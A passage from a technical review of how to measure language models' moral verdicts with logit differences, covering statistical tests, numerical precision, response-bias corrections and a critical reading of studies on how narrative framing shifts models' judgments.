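|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 3 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| 4 | −5 | −6 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | −8 | +9 |
| 6 | −7 | −5 | −2 |

The mean shift is 18 / 6, or +3, and five of the six shifts are positive. Only items 1 and 5 change from "No" to "Yes". The logit differences vary widely across dilemmas, from −8 to +6, and subtracting within each item removes most of that variation. If the researcher had used different dilemmas for the two framings, a difference of 3 between the averages could easily have come from the choice of dilemmas.

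A sign-flip permutation test checks whether a mean shift of +3 could be due to chance. It assumes that framing has no effect, so the labels "sympathetic" and "condemning" are interchangeable within each item, and each shift could as easily have had the opposite sign. Six items have 64 possible patterns of signs. The mean is at least 3 in four of them: when all six shifts are positive, and when only item 3, only item 4 or only item 6 is negative. Reversing every sign in those four patterns gives four more with a mean of −3 or lower, so the p-value is 8/64, or 0.125. By the usual standard of 0.05, this is not enough evidence that framing matters. With only five items, the p-value could never fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the shifts.

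A bootstrap interval estimates how much the mean would vary with other items. The computer draws six items from the table at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean shift. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the means run from +0.3 to +5.8. Simple bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few items, which is why this one excludes zero although the permutation test found no clear effect. An interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for the small sample, runs from −0.9 to +6.9. Shi used the corresponding paired t-test, with 60 items in each group.

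*Decoded but Unused* followed the same plan with a hundred dilemmas, 10,000 random sign patterns and 10,000 bootstrap samples. The tuned Gemma model's mean shift was +12.18, with a p-value of 0.0001 and an interval from 9.48 to 14.82. The median shift was only +6.83, so some very large shifts pulled up the mean. Reporting only the mean would make the typical dilemma look almost twice as sensitive to framing as it was.

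### Why paraphrases are not new items

Writing several paraphrases of each dilemma, say ten, is a good way to make the results less dependent on wording, but the resulting sixty prompts still cover only six dilemmas and are not independent observations. Suppose every paraphrase gave the same shift as the table lists for its dilemma. Treating the sixty shifts as independent would narrow the t-interval from between −0.9 and +6.9 to between +2.1 and +3.9. The effect would then look well established, even though the extra prompts add no information about dilemmas beyond the original six.

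The simplest solution is to average over each item's paraphrases and then analyse the item averages. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) average over prompt variants this way in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. Alternatively, the bootstrap can draw whole items, each with all its paraphrases and framings.

Measurements from the same group may not be independent, so some studies treat each group as one unit in the analysis. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured 802 altered copies of language models but treated only the 54 combinations of original model and text collection as independent. In *Same Model, Different People*, which covers hospital readmission and other tasks, Zhang and Chu (2026) planned to resample 19,938 hospital stays but switched to resampling the 13,998 patients.

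### Averaging before or after converting

Researchers who want to report a probability have to decide whether to average the logit differences first or convert each one first. The results can be very different. Take two items with differences of +10 and −2:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +10 | −2 | +4 |
| Two-answer probability of Yes | 0.99995 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

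Converting the average difference of +4 gives a probability of 0.98, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.56. If the model had to choose between "Yes" and "No", it would say "Yes" about 56 per cent of the time over the two items, so 0.98 is far too high. Because probabilities saturate, a very strong "Yes" on one item can outweigh a moderate "No" on another in the average difference, but not in the average probability. Jaipersaud and Creager state that converting an average logit difference does not generally give the average probability.

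An average logit difference near zero, such as the tuned Gemma model's +0.10 under the sympathetic framing in *Decoded but Unused*, is ambiguous. The model's logit difference may have been near zero on most dilemmas, or it may have strongly favoured "Yes" on half of them and "No" on the other half. Only the results for individual items can distinguish these cases.

### When a small shift is only rounding

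Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping fewer digits. The format stores 7 bits for the digits after the leading one (*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, 2026), which allows 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 16 and 32, the step is therefore 16 / 128, or 0.125. Logits of 18.06 and 18.07 round to 18.000 and 18.125, so a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.125.

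A shift combines four logits. If all four lie between 16 and 32, this last rounding can put each off by up to 0.0625, and so the shift by up to 0.25. An error of that size hardly matters for a shift of 12, but it does for a single prompt with a shift of 0.1. Averaging over many items partly cancels the errors. Felicio found that the two most likely tokens had exactly the same logit in 1.16 per cent of steps for the median combination of model and text, and 6.21 per cent for the highest.

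Zhang and Chu tested how numerical precision affects a model's decisions. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model classify 204,204 public records by the logit difference between two label words. Compared with 64-bit arithmetic, strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions, and a bfloat16 setup changed 586, or about 0.3 per cent.

Felicio's remedy was to compute the output layer in 32 bits. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards would not help, because rounding has already removed the digits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that rounding in earlier layers remains. Running the whole model in 32 bits is therefore safest for very small shifts.

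### Getting the log probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its logits. Companies that offer closed models often return only a few log probabilities, or none. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore scored open models by log probability but had to score closed ones by their generated text.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation warns that supported settings differ between models, so a researcher should send a test request to the exact model before planning an experiment that needs log probabilities. A user reports in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, on OpenAI's forum, that a request for the 20 most likely tokens works with the older GPT-4.1 nano. Reports on the GPT-5 series are mixed. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread last active in March 2026, quotes an error message that refuses log probabilities for reasoning models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*,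 posted in January 2026, a user got them with reasoning switched off, but not when asking for output in a fixed format. An undated reply on Google's forum, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, says that Gemini did not yet return them through its OpenAI-compatible interface.

A list of 20 tokens may not include both candidates. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) estimates a missing candidate's probability from the probability left over outside the list, whereas *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* never estimates missing values. Estimating them is reasonable when the measure is a probability, since a missing answer's probability is close to zero anyway. It is risky for logit differences, because probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are 6.9 logits apart.

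A token missing from the list can't be more likely than the last one listed, so the list still sets a limit on the difference. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.97 and the twentieth and last token has 0.00001, a missing "No" means that the difference is at least about 11.5. Leaving such items out would remove those on which the model most strongly favours one answer.

A researcher who can't get log probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works when both answers are fairly common. But with a logit difference of 8 in favour of "Yes", a thousand forced choices would produce 0.3 "No" answers on average, and with a difference of 12, only 0.006. In both cases the researcher would most likely see a thousand "Yes" answers and miss the shift of 4 logits.

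## How much of the difference comes from the answer's wording, label or position?

A logit difference of −2 between "Yes" and "No" may reflect the model's negative judgement of the act, or only a tendency to answer "No". Response bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its word, label or position, regardless of what the question is about. Researchers can cancel some of this bias by asking the question in several versions, or they can estimate the bias and subtract it. Subtraction can work very well on questions with known answers, but on moral questions it may remove the model's actual stance.

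### Splitting the difference into parts

As a rough model, the measured difference is a sum of three terms:

measured difference = content + word + position

Suppose the content of a question moves a model 1 logit toward judging an act justified, the word "No" gets a 2-logit advantage whatever the question, and the answer listed first gets a 0.5-logit advantage. The table gives the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" for two opposite questions, each with the answers in both orders.

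| Question | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the act justified? | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Was the act unjustified? | −2.5 | −3.5 | −3 |

Averaging over the two orders cancels the position term but not the word term. The first question's average of −1 therefore makes the model appear to condemn the act, although the content term favours it. Reversing the question separates the content and word terms, because it flips the sign of the content term but leaves the pull toward "No" unchanged. Half the difference between the two questions' averages is the content term, +1, and half their sum is the word term, −2. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applies this kind of crossed design to moral dilemmas. The calculation assumes that the terms simply add up and that the model treats the two questions as exact opposites.

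### Swapping lettered options

When options are labelled A and B, label and position normally change together, because A comes first. Swapping the two options reverses both. Suppose one option's content gives it a lead of 1 logit, and the model has a bias of 8 logits toward the letter A. The logit difference in favour of that option is then 9 when it is labelled A and −7 when it is labelled B. The average of the two values is the content term, 1, and half the gap between them is the bias, 8.

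Researchers who count choices instead of averaging logits would miss the content term. The model would pick the option nearly always in one order and almost never in the other, so the total would be 50 per cent, which looks like neutrality. Many studies, including *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), present each pair of options in both orders. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) warn in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this can make a model look neutral. They gave nine models 18 value dilemmas, 40 times each, with half the trials in each order. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so each option received half the choices.

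Opus most often chose the same letter in both orders of the options on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. A model choosing at random would do so on about a third. With different access settings and reasoning switched on, both counts fell to 4. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of such dilemmas beside any average. Averaged logit differences are more informative than the choices here, because an average of 1 still shows a preference that can't be seen in the choices. But when the bias towards a letter or position is eight times as large as the preference, the whole result could come from a small error in assuming that the two simply add together, so the bias needs reporting too.

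Questions with four options have more possible orders. A cheap method shows the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities, which adds their logarithms. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, work out which letter preferences this cancels. Reversal moves an option from A to D or from B to C, so each option receives the preferences for one of those pairs of letters:

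| Preference, in logits | A | B | C | D | A and D together | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from A to D | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours the outer letters | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +4 | −4 |

The steady drift cancels, but the preference for outer letters remains. Rotating the options through all four positions would cancel both, but would take twice as much compute.

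Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 sets of questions. Multiplying the two probabilities removed about a third of the cases in which a model's answer changed with the order, while dividing by an estimate of the model's letter preference removed almost none. Yet both methods roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the right answer, from 16.7 percentage points to 8.2 and 9.6, so that measure alone could make them look equivalent. Multiplying also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it raised the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points.

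### When labels and order dominate a survey

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They read the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. Among base models, the spread of the answers depended mainly on the model's size and hardly at all on the question. Among people, by contrast, most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, while answers about sex divide almost evenly.

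Researchers measured bias toward "A" by averaging its probability over different orders of the options and subtracting the share it would get if all letters were equally likely. Every model they tested had a substantial bias toward or away from "A", especially models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the order of the options for sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

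Averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but they weren't consistently closer to the census. GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. This undermines claims that a model represents one social group better than another, because a model with uniform answers will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. It doesn't prove that the models had no leanings, since a model that always answers "A" also has a uniform average.

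The direction of the bias varies. *QSTN* (2025) reports that all nine models in an earlier study by the same group favoured an answer more when it came last. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of survey answers moved the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again in favour of later options. All the models in that study were built on Phi-3-mini, a small model. Individual answers can change even when the average barely moves. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that using one fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8 per cent of items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved.

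*ABCD* (2026) replaces the letters with identical dashes and has the model give the full text of its choice. This removes the label term, but the wording of each option then affects its score.

### Several wordings of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes why wording matters. In one example, a question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", a correct answer that is not on the list, and leave "Whirlpool bath" with less than "Puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

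Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub, such as "the answer is:". In logarithms, this is a subtraction:

corrected score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | stub)

With invented numbers:

| Answer | After the question | After the stub | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 |
| Puddle | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 10 |

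The uncorrected log-odds of "Whirlpool bath" against "Puddle" are −0.69. The corrected difference is +3.0, because the question raised the probability of "Whirlpool bath" far more than that of "Puddle". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent. On another science set, ARC-Easy, it lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a similar loss on ARC-Easy with a much smaller model, from 71.6 to 61.2 per cent.

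*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple test for whether competing wordings could have changed the choice. They can't change the top answer when the off-list probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is off-list. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. Competition can still change the size of the logit difference, which in this example would fall from 0.45 to 0.20.

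Listing the options in the prompt mostly solves the problem. When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have changed no more than 5 per cent of answers. For models that benefited from seeing the options, dividing by the neutral probability generally lowered accuracy. A neutral prompt can also be a poor baseline. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) abandoned one that left out the list of options, because a model's prior preferences among options depend on whether it sees the list and how long the list is. The paper's three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option as little as 58 per cent of the time.

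### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

When every question has the same answers, such as "Positive" and "Negative", a researcher can try to measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) by replacing the text to classify with "N/A", which should leave an unbiased model undecided. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent, which is a logit difference of 0.48. Subtracting 0.48 from every logit difference makes the model neutral on "N/A". A review that scored 55 per cent positive, a difference of 0.20, would then be classified as negative, with a difference of −0.28.

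The bias comes partly from the examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours labels that appear often in the prompt or near its end, and words that are common in its training data. With three positive examples and then a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. In statistics, calibration usually means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right, which their method does not test.

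"N/A" isn't always neutral. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the two match, so the model leans toward saying that the sentence answers the question. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that on such a task the content-free correction lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent. Their alternative, batch calibration, takes each answer's log probability and subtracts its average over a batch of real questions. It needs no answer key, and about ten questions were enough for good results. Over 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2 per cent without correction, 62.4 with the content-free method and 74.4 with batch calibration.

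### RBCorr

Batch calibration can go wrong when most of the right answers in the batch are the same. If nine in ten are "No", a model that gets them all right will have a negative average logit difference, and the correction will push its answers toward "Yes". RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova's method, avoids this by averaging over questions with known answers, chosen so that each answer is right equally often, and about a hundred questions are enough.

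Suppose a model's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No" is −1 whenever "Yes" is right and −5 whenever "No" is right. The model always answers "No", so it scores 50 per cent on a balanced set. Subtracting the average difference, −3, gives +2 and −2, which makes every answer right. The logits already distinguished the two kinds of question, but zero was the wrong threshold.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. They used about 6,600 yes-no questions, 12,000 entailment questions (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?) and 12,000 four-option questions. Before correction, the models leaned moderately toward "No" on yes-no questions and strongly toward the label "1", meaning neither, on entailment. Their choices among A, B, C and D were more even. Larger and instruction-tuned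 models were usually less biased. Here are results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with changes in percentage points:

| Task | Version | Accuracy before | Content-free | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (yes-no) | base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading (yes-no) | tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | base | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | tuned | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
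| Science (four options) | base | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Science (four options) | tuned | 56.5% | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

On the reading task, the base model gave one of the two answers about 91 per cent of the time, although each was right on half the questions. With RBCorr, the model gave the two answers almost equally often and its accuracy rose to 87.9 per cent, slightly above the tuned model's uncorrected score. So most of the apparent gap between the two versions came from response bias. The four-option questions had less bias to remove, and RBCorr made almost no difference.

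The corrections rarely worked outside the conditions in which Bhatt and Ivanova estimated them. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10.4 per cent of transfers between models succeeded, even within one family, and the same percentage succeeded between prompt formats. Between data sets with the same type of question, 21.9 per cent succeeded. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's bias toward "No" once and subtract it in every later experiment.

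### Moral questions have no answer key

RBCorr requires correct answers, and disputed moral questions have no agreed ones. Batch calibration doesn't need them, but it treats the average difference as bias. Suppose a model's differences between "Yes" and "No" on six acts are −4, −5, −3, −6, −4 and −2. Subtracting the mean of −4 gives 0, −1, +1, −2, 0 and +2, so the model now seems to approve of two acts and to be undecided about two more. That would be right if the −4 came entirely from bias toward the word "No". If the model condemns all six acts, the correction has removed its stance. The six differences alone don't distinguish these two cases. The correction does preserve the order of the acts and the distances between them.

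In a framing experiment, the choice of which mean to subtract can determine whether the framing appears to have an effect. In the earlier paired-design example, the six invented dilemmas had a mean logit difference of −0.5 under the sympathetic framing and −3.5 under the condemning one, a mean shift of 3. Subtracting a common mean from both conditions preserves this shift, but subtracting each condition's own mean reduces it to zero, however strongly the framing affected the model.

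A researcher could instead estimate the bias from factual questions about the same stories, such as whether the driver pulled the lever, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. But the low success rate between data sets is a reason not to rely on this alone. Reversing the moral question and the printed order estimates the bias from the dilemma itself and needs no answer key. This is best done separately under each framing. A constant bias would cancel in the shift, but Bhatt and Ivanova's results between prompts suggest that the bias may not be constant, although their prompt formats differed in other ways than two descriptions of the same event would.

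## What have logit differences shown about moral judgment under different framings?

In an early survey of moral judgment in language models, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They sampled written answers and sorted them by the action favoured instead of reading logits, because GPT-4 and several other models did not offer direct access to their token probabilities. In the 687 clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the common-sense action. In the 680 ambiguous ones, most models were undecided, but GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a few others clearly favoured one action, with an average split of roughly 80 to 20.

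Each ambiguous scenario got sixty answers, ten for each of six ways of asking. That is enough to detect an 80–20 split, but not a small change in how often a rare answer appears. Two studies from 2026 used logit differences instead.

### One event, three versions

For *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took fifty dilemmas from the manga *Attack on Titan* and fifty from *Game of Thrones*. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each and asked whether the actions were justified. In one dilemma, a military leader unleashes a march of giants that will kill about 80 per cent of humanity. The sympathetic version is his own account, in which every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy who dies in the march tells the condemning version. The abstract version summarises the case without names.

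In instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, the sympathetic version gave a higher logit difference than the condemning one on 83 of the 100 dilemmas, and the average shift was +12.18. The last column below converts each average into the two-answer probability it would give on a single dilemma.

| Version | Average of Yes minus No | Two-answer probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning | about −12 | 0.000006 |
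| Abstract | about −8 | 0.0003 |
| Sympathetic | +0.10 | 0.52 |

An average near balance does not mean that sympathetic wording persuaded the model that the acts were justified. The shifts probably varied widely between dilemmas, because the confidence interval for the mean implies a standard deviation of about 14 logits, but the paper does not report how many verdicts changed. Part of the −12 may also come from a bias toward the word "No", since Huang found widespread yes-no bias in moral dilemmas.

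The versions also differ in more than tone. In the sympathetic version, the leader says he looked for another way and found none, whereas the abstract version states that a smaller demonstration of the weapon would have been enough. In a *Game of Thrones* example, a servant with limited mental capacity dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his courage, and the condemning one blames the family he served for using him. "These actions" would most naturally mean the servant's in the first and the family's in the second, so a careful human reader could consistently answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. If many of the dilemmas are like these two, some of the 12 logits reflect different facts or actors.

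### A probe that works in both models

The base model's shifts averaged +0.04, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.16, and 51 of the 100 were positive. The simplest explanation would be that the base model does not distinguish the framings at all.

Konrad and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's internal activity. With h for the residual stream at the last token, w for a list of learned weights and b for a learned constant, the rule is:

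guess "sympathetic" if w · h + b > 0, otherwise guess "condemning"

They tested each probe on a dilemma with no version in its training data. At the best layer, the probe identified the framing correctly 96.5 per cent of the time in the tuned model and 92.0 per cent in the base model. So the base model's activity differs between the framings, although its logit difference does not.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may never use it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that removed the information a probe had found and then measured the model's performance. A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model needed the information.

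It is also unclear what these probes detected. Accuracy was at least 85 per cent at every layer, including the earliest, where a model has done little processing. Emotional words or the narrator's identity might be enough to tell the versions apart. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the study with forty *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, reports a peak accuracy of 80 per cent after controlling for writing style. The probes show that the base model represents some difference between the texts, but not necessarily their moral framing.

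### Were "Yes" and "No" live answers for the base model?

Another possible explanation for the base model's null result is that the model was about to write something other than "Yes" or "No". *Decoded but Unused* reports neither the probability of the two words nor the prompt format used for the base model.

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, gave the base version of Gemma 4 31B, a larger and newer relative, multiple-choice questions in two formats. The answer letters had a combined probability of 0.13 per cent when the prompt used chat markers, which a base model has never seen, and 66.1 per cent when it was plain text ending in "Answer:". Geuter and colleagues compared only the letters with one another in both formats, yet accuracy on one test set was 41.1 per cent with the chat format and 76.6 per cent with plain text, so the wrong format also made the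 comparison between the answers much less informative.

If Konrad and colleagues used a chat prompt for both versions of Gemma-3-4B, the same thing may have happened to them. The base model's shifts had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 logits, so its logit difference barely changed between sympathetic and condemning texts. This could mean that the two words were not answers the model was likely to give, or that framing does not affect the model's judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* guards against the first possibility by counting a base model's choice only when the option letters have a combined probability of at least 0.5. Asking a few factual yes-or-no questions about the same stories would also help. If the base model's logit difference changed with the facts but not with the framing, the null result would be convincing.

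Konrad and colleagues scored "Yes" and "No" with a leading space, but replies in Gemma's chat format, as in Qwen3's, start on a new line and would normally begin without a space. This raises a smaller question about how likely the tuned model was to write either word, but its shift of 12 logits is still a large effect of framing on the two scores.

The paper's main claim, that instruction tuning connected an existing representation of framing to the verdict, remains uncertain because it rests on one pair of models. Konrad and colleagues describe Gemma-3-4B as the only suitable public pair they knew of, but base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are also public, and *Principled Under Pressure* tested both.

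### How framing reaches the verdict in the tuned model

To find where framing affects the answer, Konrad and colleagues patched the residual stream at the prompt's last token in layer 20 of 34. They used the 83 dilemmas on which the two framings differed by at least 2 logits. Copying activity from the condemning run into the sympathetic run recovered 0.885 of the gap, and copying in the other direction recovered 0.521. They attribute this difference to the model's general lean toward "No", which makes it easier to push toward that answer.

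The figures depend heavily on which dilemmas are included. On the 65 with a gap of at least 4 logits, recovery fell to 0.787 and 0.234. If all four numbers are averages, the 18 dilemmas excluded by this stricter cutoff must have averaged about 1.24 and 1.56, so patching them overshot the full effect on average. Recovery ratios are least stable when the gap is small, so the stricter figures deserve more trust. By those figures, the activity at layer 20 accounts for most of the model's shift toward condemning an act and about a quarter of the shift away from condemning it.

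At that depth, the information about framing is not yet represented as a lean toward "Yes". Konrad and colleagues measured this with the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. One direction was the average difference between sympathetic and condemning activity, and the other was the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the unembedding. In the tuned model, the cosine stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, then rose to 0.31, an angle of about 72 degrees, at layer 25. In the base model, it always stayed within about 0.05 of zero. The paper's headline figure, an alignment 8.4 times as large after tuning, is so high mainly because the base model's value is close to zero.

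In a second experiment, Konrad and colleagues removed directions from the residual stream at layer 20. Removing the "Yes"-minus-"No" direction shrank the shift by only 20 per cent. Removing the four main directions in which the framings differ, after subtracting any part that pointed toward "Yes" or "No", shrank it by 82 per cent. The most effective of twenty random sets of four directions shrank it by 23 per cent. Later layers evidently turn the difference between the framings into a difference between the answers. A single direction is probably not enough to describe how the framings differ, since steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the gap in *Shingeki no Features*.

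Attention heads in layers 23 and 24 do much of the conversion. Konrad and colleagues ranked heads by how much more they pushed toward "Yes" under the sympathetic framing, then replaced the output of each of the top ten with its average over the dataset.

| Heads replaced | Remaining shift |
|---|---|
| None | 12.18 |
| Ten strongest toward "Yes" | 5.04 |
| Ten strongest against | 14.65 |
| Both sets | 7.51 |
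| Ten random heads, average of ten draws | 12.41 |

The top ten heads account for 59 per cent of the shift, and the location of the rest is unknown. The team chose and tested these heads on the same hundred dilemmas, which can exaggerate an effect, but the result is almost eight standard deviations from the random draws.

### How far the controls go

Length, style or famous names, rather than moral framing, might explain the shift in logit difference. On ten dilemmas matched for length, style and emotional vocabulary, the average shift was still +10.78, and all ten shifts were positive. Vocabulary alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although ten dilemmas is a small sample.

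The test of names is less conclusive. Konrad and colleagues replaced the names in the forty original *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with labels such as "Homeland H" and concluded that names do not explain the effect. But the shift fell from +8.96 to +6.19, so names may have contributed almost a third of it. A model could also recognise the plot without the original names.

Another control used thirty pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the direction from negative to positive had almost no alignment with "Yes" against "No", even when the prompt asked whether the actions were justified. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the pathway at this layer requires moral content. But at layer 32, the alignment for these descriptions reached 0.14. The paper gives no logit shifts for them, and a general tendency to answer "Yes" after pleasant text could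 still contribute at the end of the network.

They also checked whether framing affects other answer words. In the tuned model, the framing direction had an average peak alignment of 0.16 with nine evaluative pairs, such as "True" and "False", and 0.04 with five neutral pairs, such as "cat" and "dog". The pair closest to the question, "justified" and "unjustified", had an alignment of only 0.07, hardly more than the 0.05 for "north" and "south". Framing had a much larger effect on the scores of words the model was likely to reply with than on the scores of "justified" and "unjustified".

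All ten tuned models in the study shifted in the same direction, and none of the confidence intervals included zero:

| Model | Average shift | Share of positive shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +13.75 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.30 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-27B | +5.46 | 89% |
| Gemma-3-4B | +12.18 | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +12.90 | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +7.89 | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +15.33 | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +17.71 | 90% |
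| Qwen-2.5-32B | +17.75 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.60 | 84% |

The shift grows with model size in the Qwen family but shrinks with model size in Gemma 2. Llama's average shift is less than a third of Gemma-3-4B's, but about the same share of dilemmas shifted toward "Yes" in both models. Llama's smaller average may therefore reflect a narrower spread of logits rather than lower sensitivity to framing.

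### When sympathy backfired

On 17 of the hundred dilemmas, Gemma-3-4B was less favourable under the sympathetic version than under the condemning one. Konrad and colleagues had classified every dilemma by its narrator without looking at the model's responses. In 15 of the 17, the wrongdoer narrates the sympathetic version in the first person. These narrators include an abusive parent, a war criminal, an executioner, groups defending a mass killing, and people explaining afterwards what they did under coercion.

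Without those 15 dilemmas, the average shift rises to +15.22, and 98 per cent of the shifts are positive. Konrad and colleagues infer that when an act is plainly wrong, the model responds to the act whatever the narrator's attitude, and the effect of framing is suppressed. But suppression would bring the shift to about zero, and the averages imply a mean of about −5 for these 15 dilemmas, so the wrongdoers' own accounts made the verdict harsher, possibly because they contain confessions. The leader who releases the giants, for example, calls his act a sin. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test would require versions in which the wrongdoer defends the act without admitting guilt.

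A test with many dilemmas about first-person wrongdoers would produce a small average shift, because large positive and negative shifts would cancel.

### Questions about rules and questions about consequences

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi varied the question instead of the story. Rule questions cited a norm and asked whether the action was acceptable given that norm. Consequence questions asked about the same kind of action given its effects on the people involved. The scenarios and right answers came from three existing collections. The main test set had 240 items, 60 for each of the four combinations of question type and right answer.

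Shi trained one linear probe to distinguish rule questions from consequence questions and another to distinguish acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first probe's direction correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and at 0.03 with the right answer. For the second, these correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. Two other tuned models gave similar results. So the models' activity represents the kind of question separately from the right answer.

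Shi then used the first direction as a steering vector at layer 10 of Qwen. A positive strength pushes the model's activity toward the pattern for consequence questions, and a negative one toward the pattern for rule questions. Each group in the main results therefore got a push toward the other kind of question:

| Question | Right answer | Strength | Average shift toward "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
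| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 |

The opposite signs in the table come from pushing the model in opposite directions, so they don't show that the same vector affects the two kinds of question differently. The table also conflicts with another in the paper, which covers layers 6 to 15 and lists −1.08 for the first cell and −0.08 for the second at the same layer and strength. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so even the direction of the effect on rule questions is uncertain.

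As a control, Shi steered the model with two random vectors at strength 40. The mean absolute shift in the logit difference was 0.78 for one and 0.64 for the other, compared with 1.72 for the probe's direction. The probe's direction clearly had a larger effect than these two, but about 40 per cent of a shift that size could come from steering in any direction. Two vectors are also too few to show how much the effects of random directions vary.

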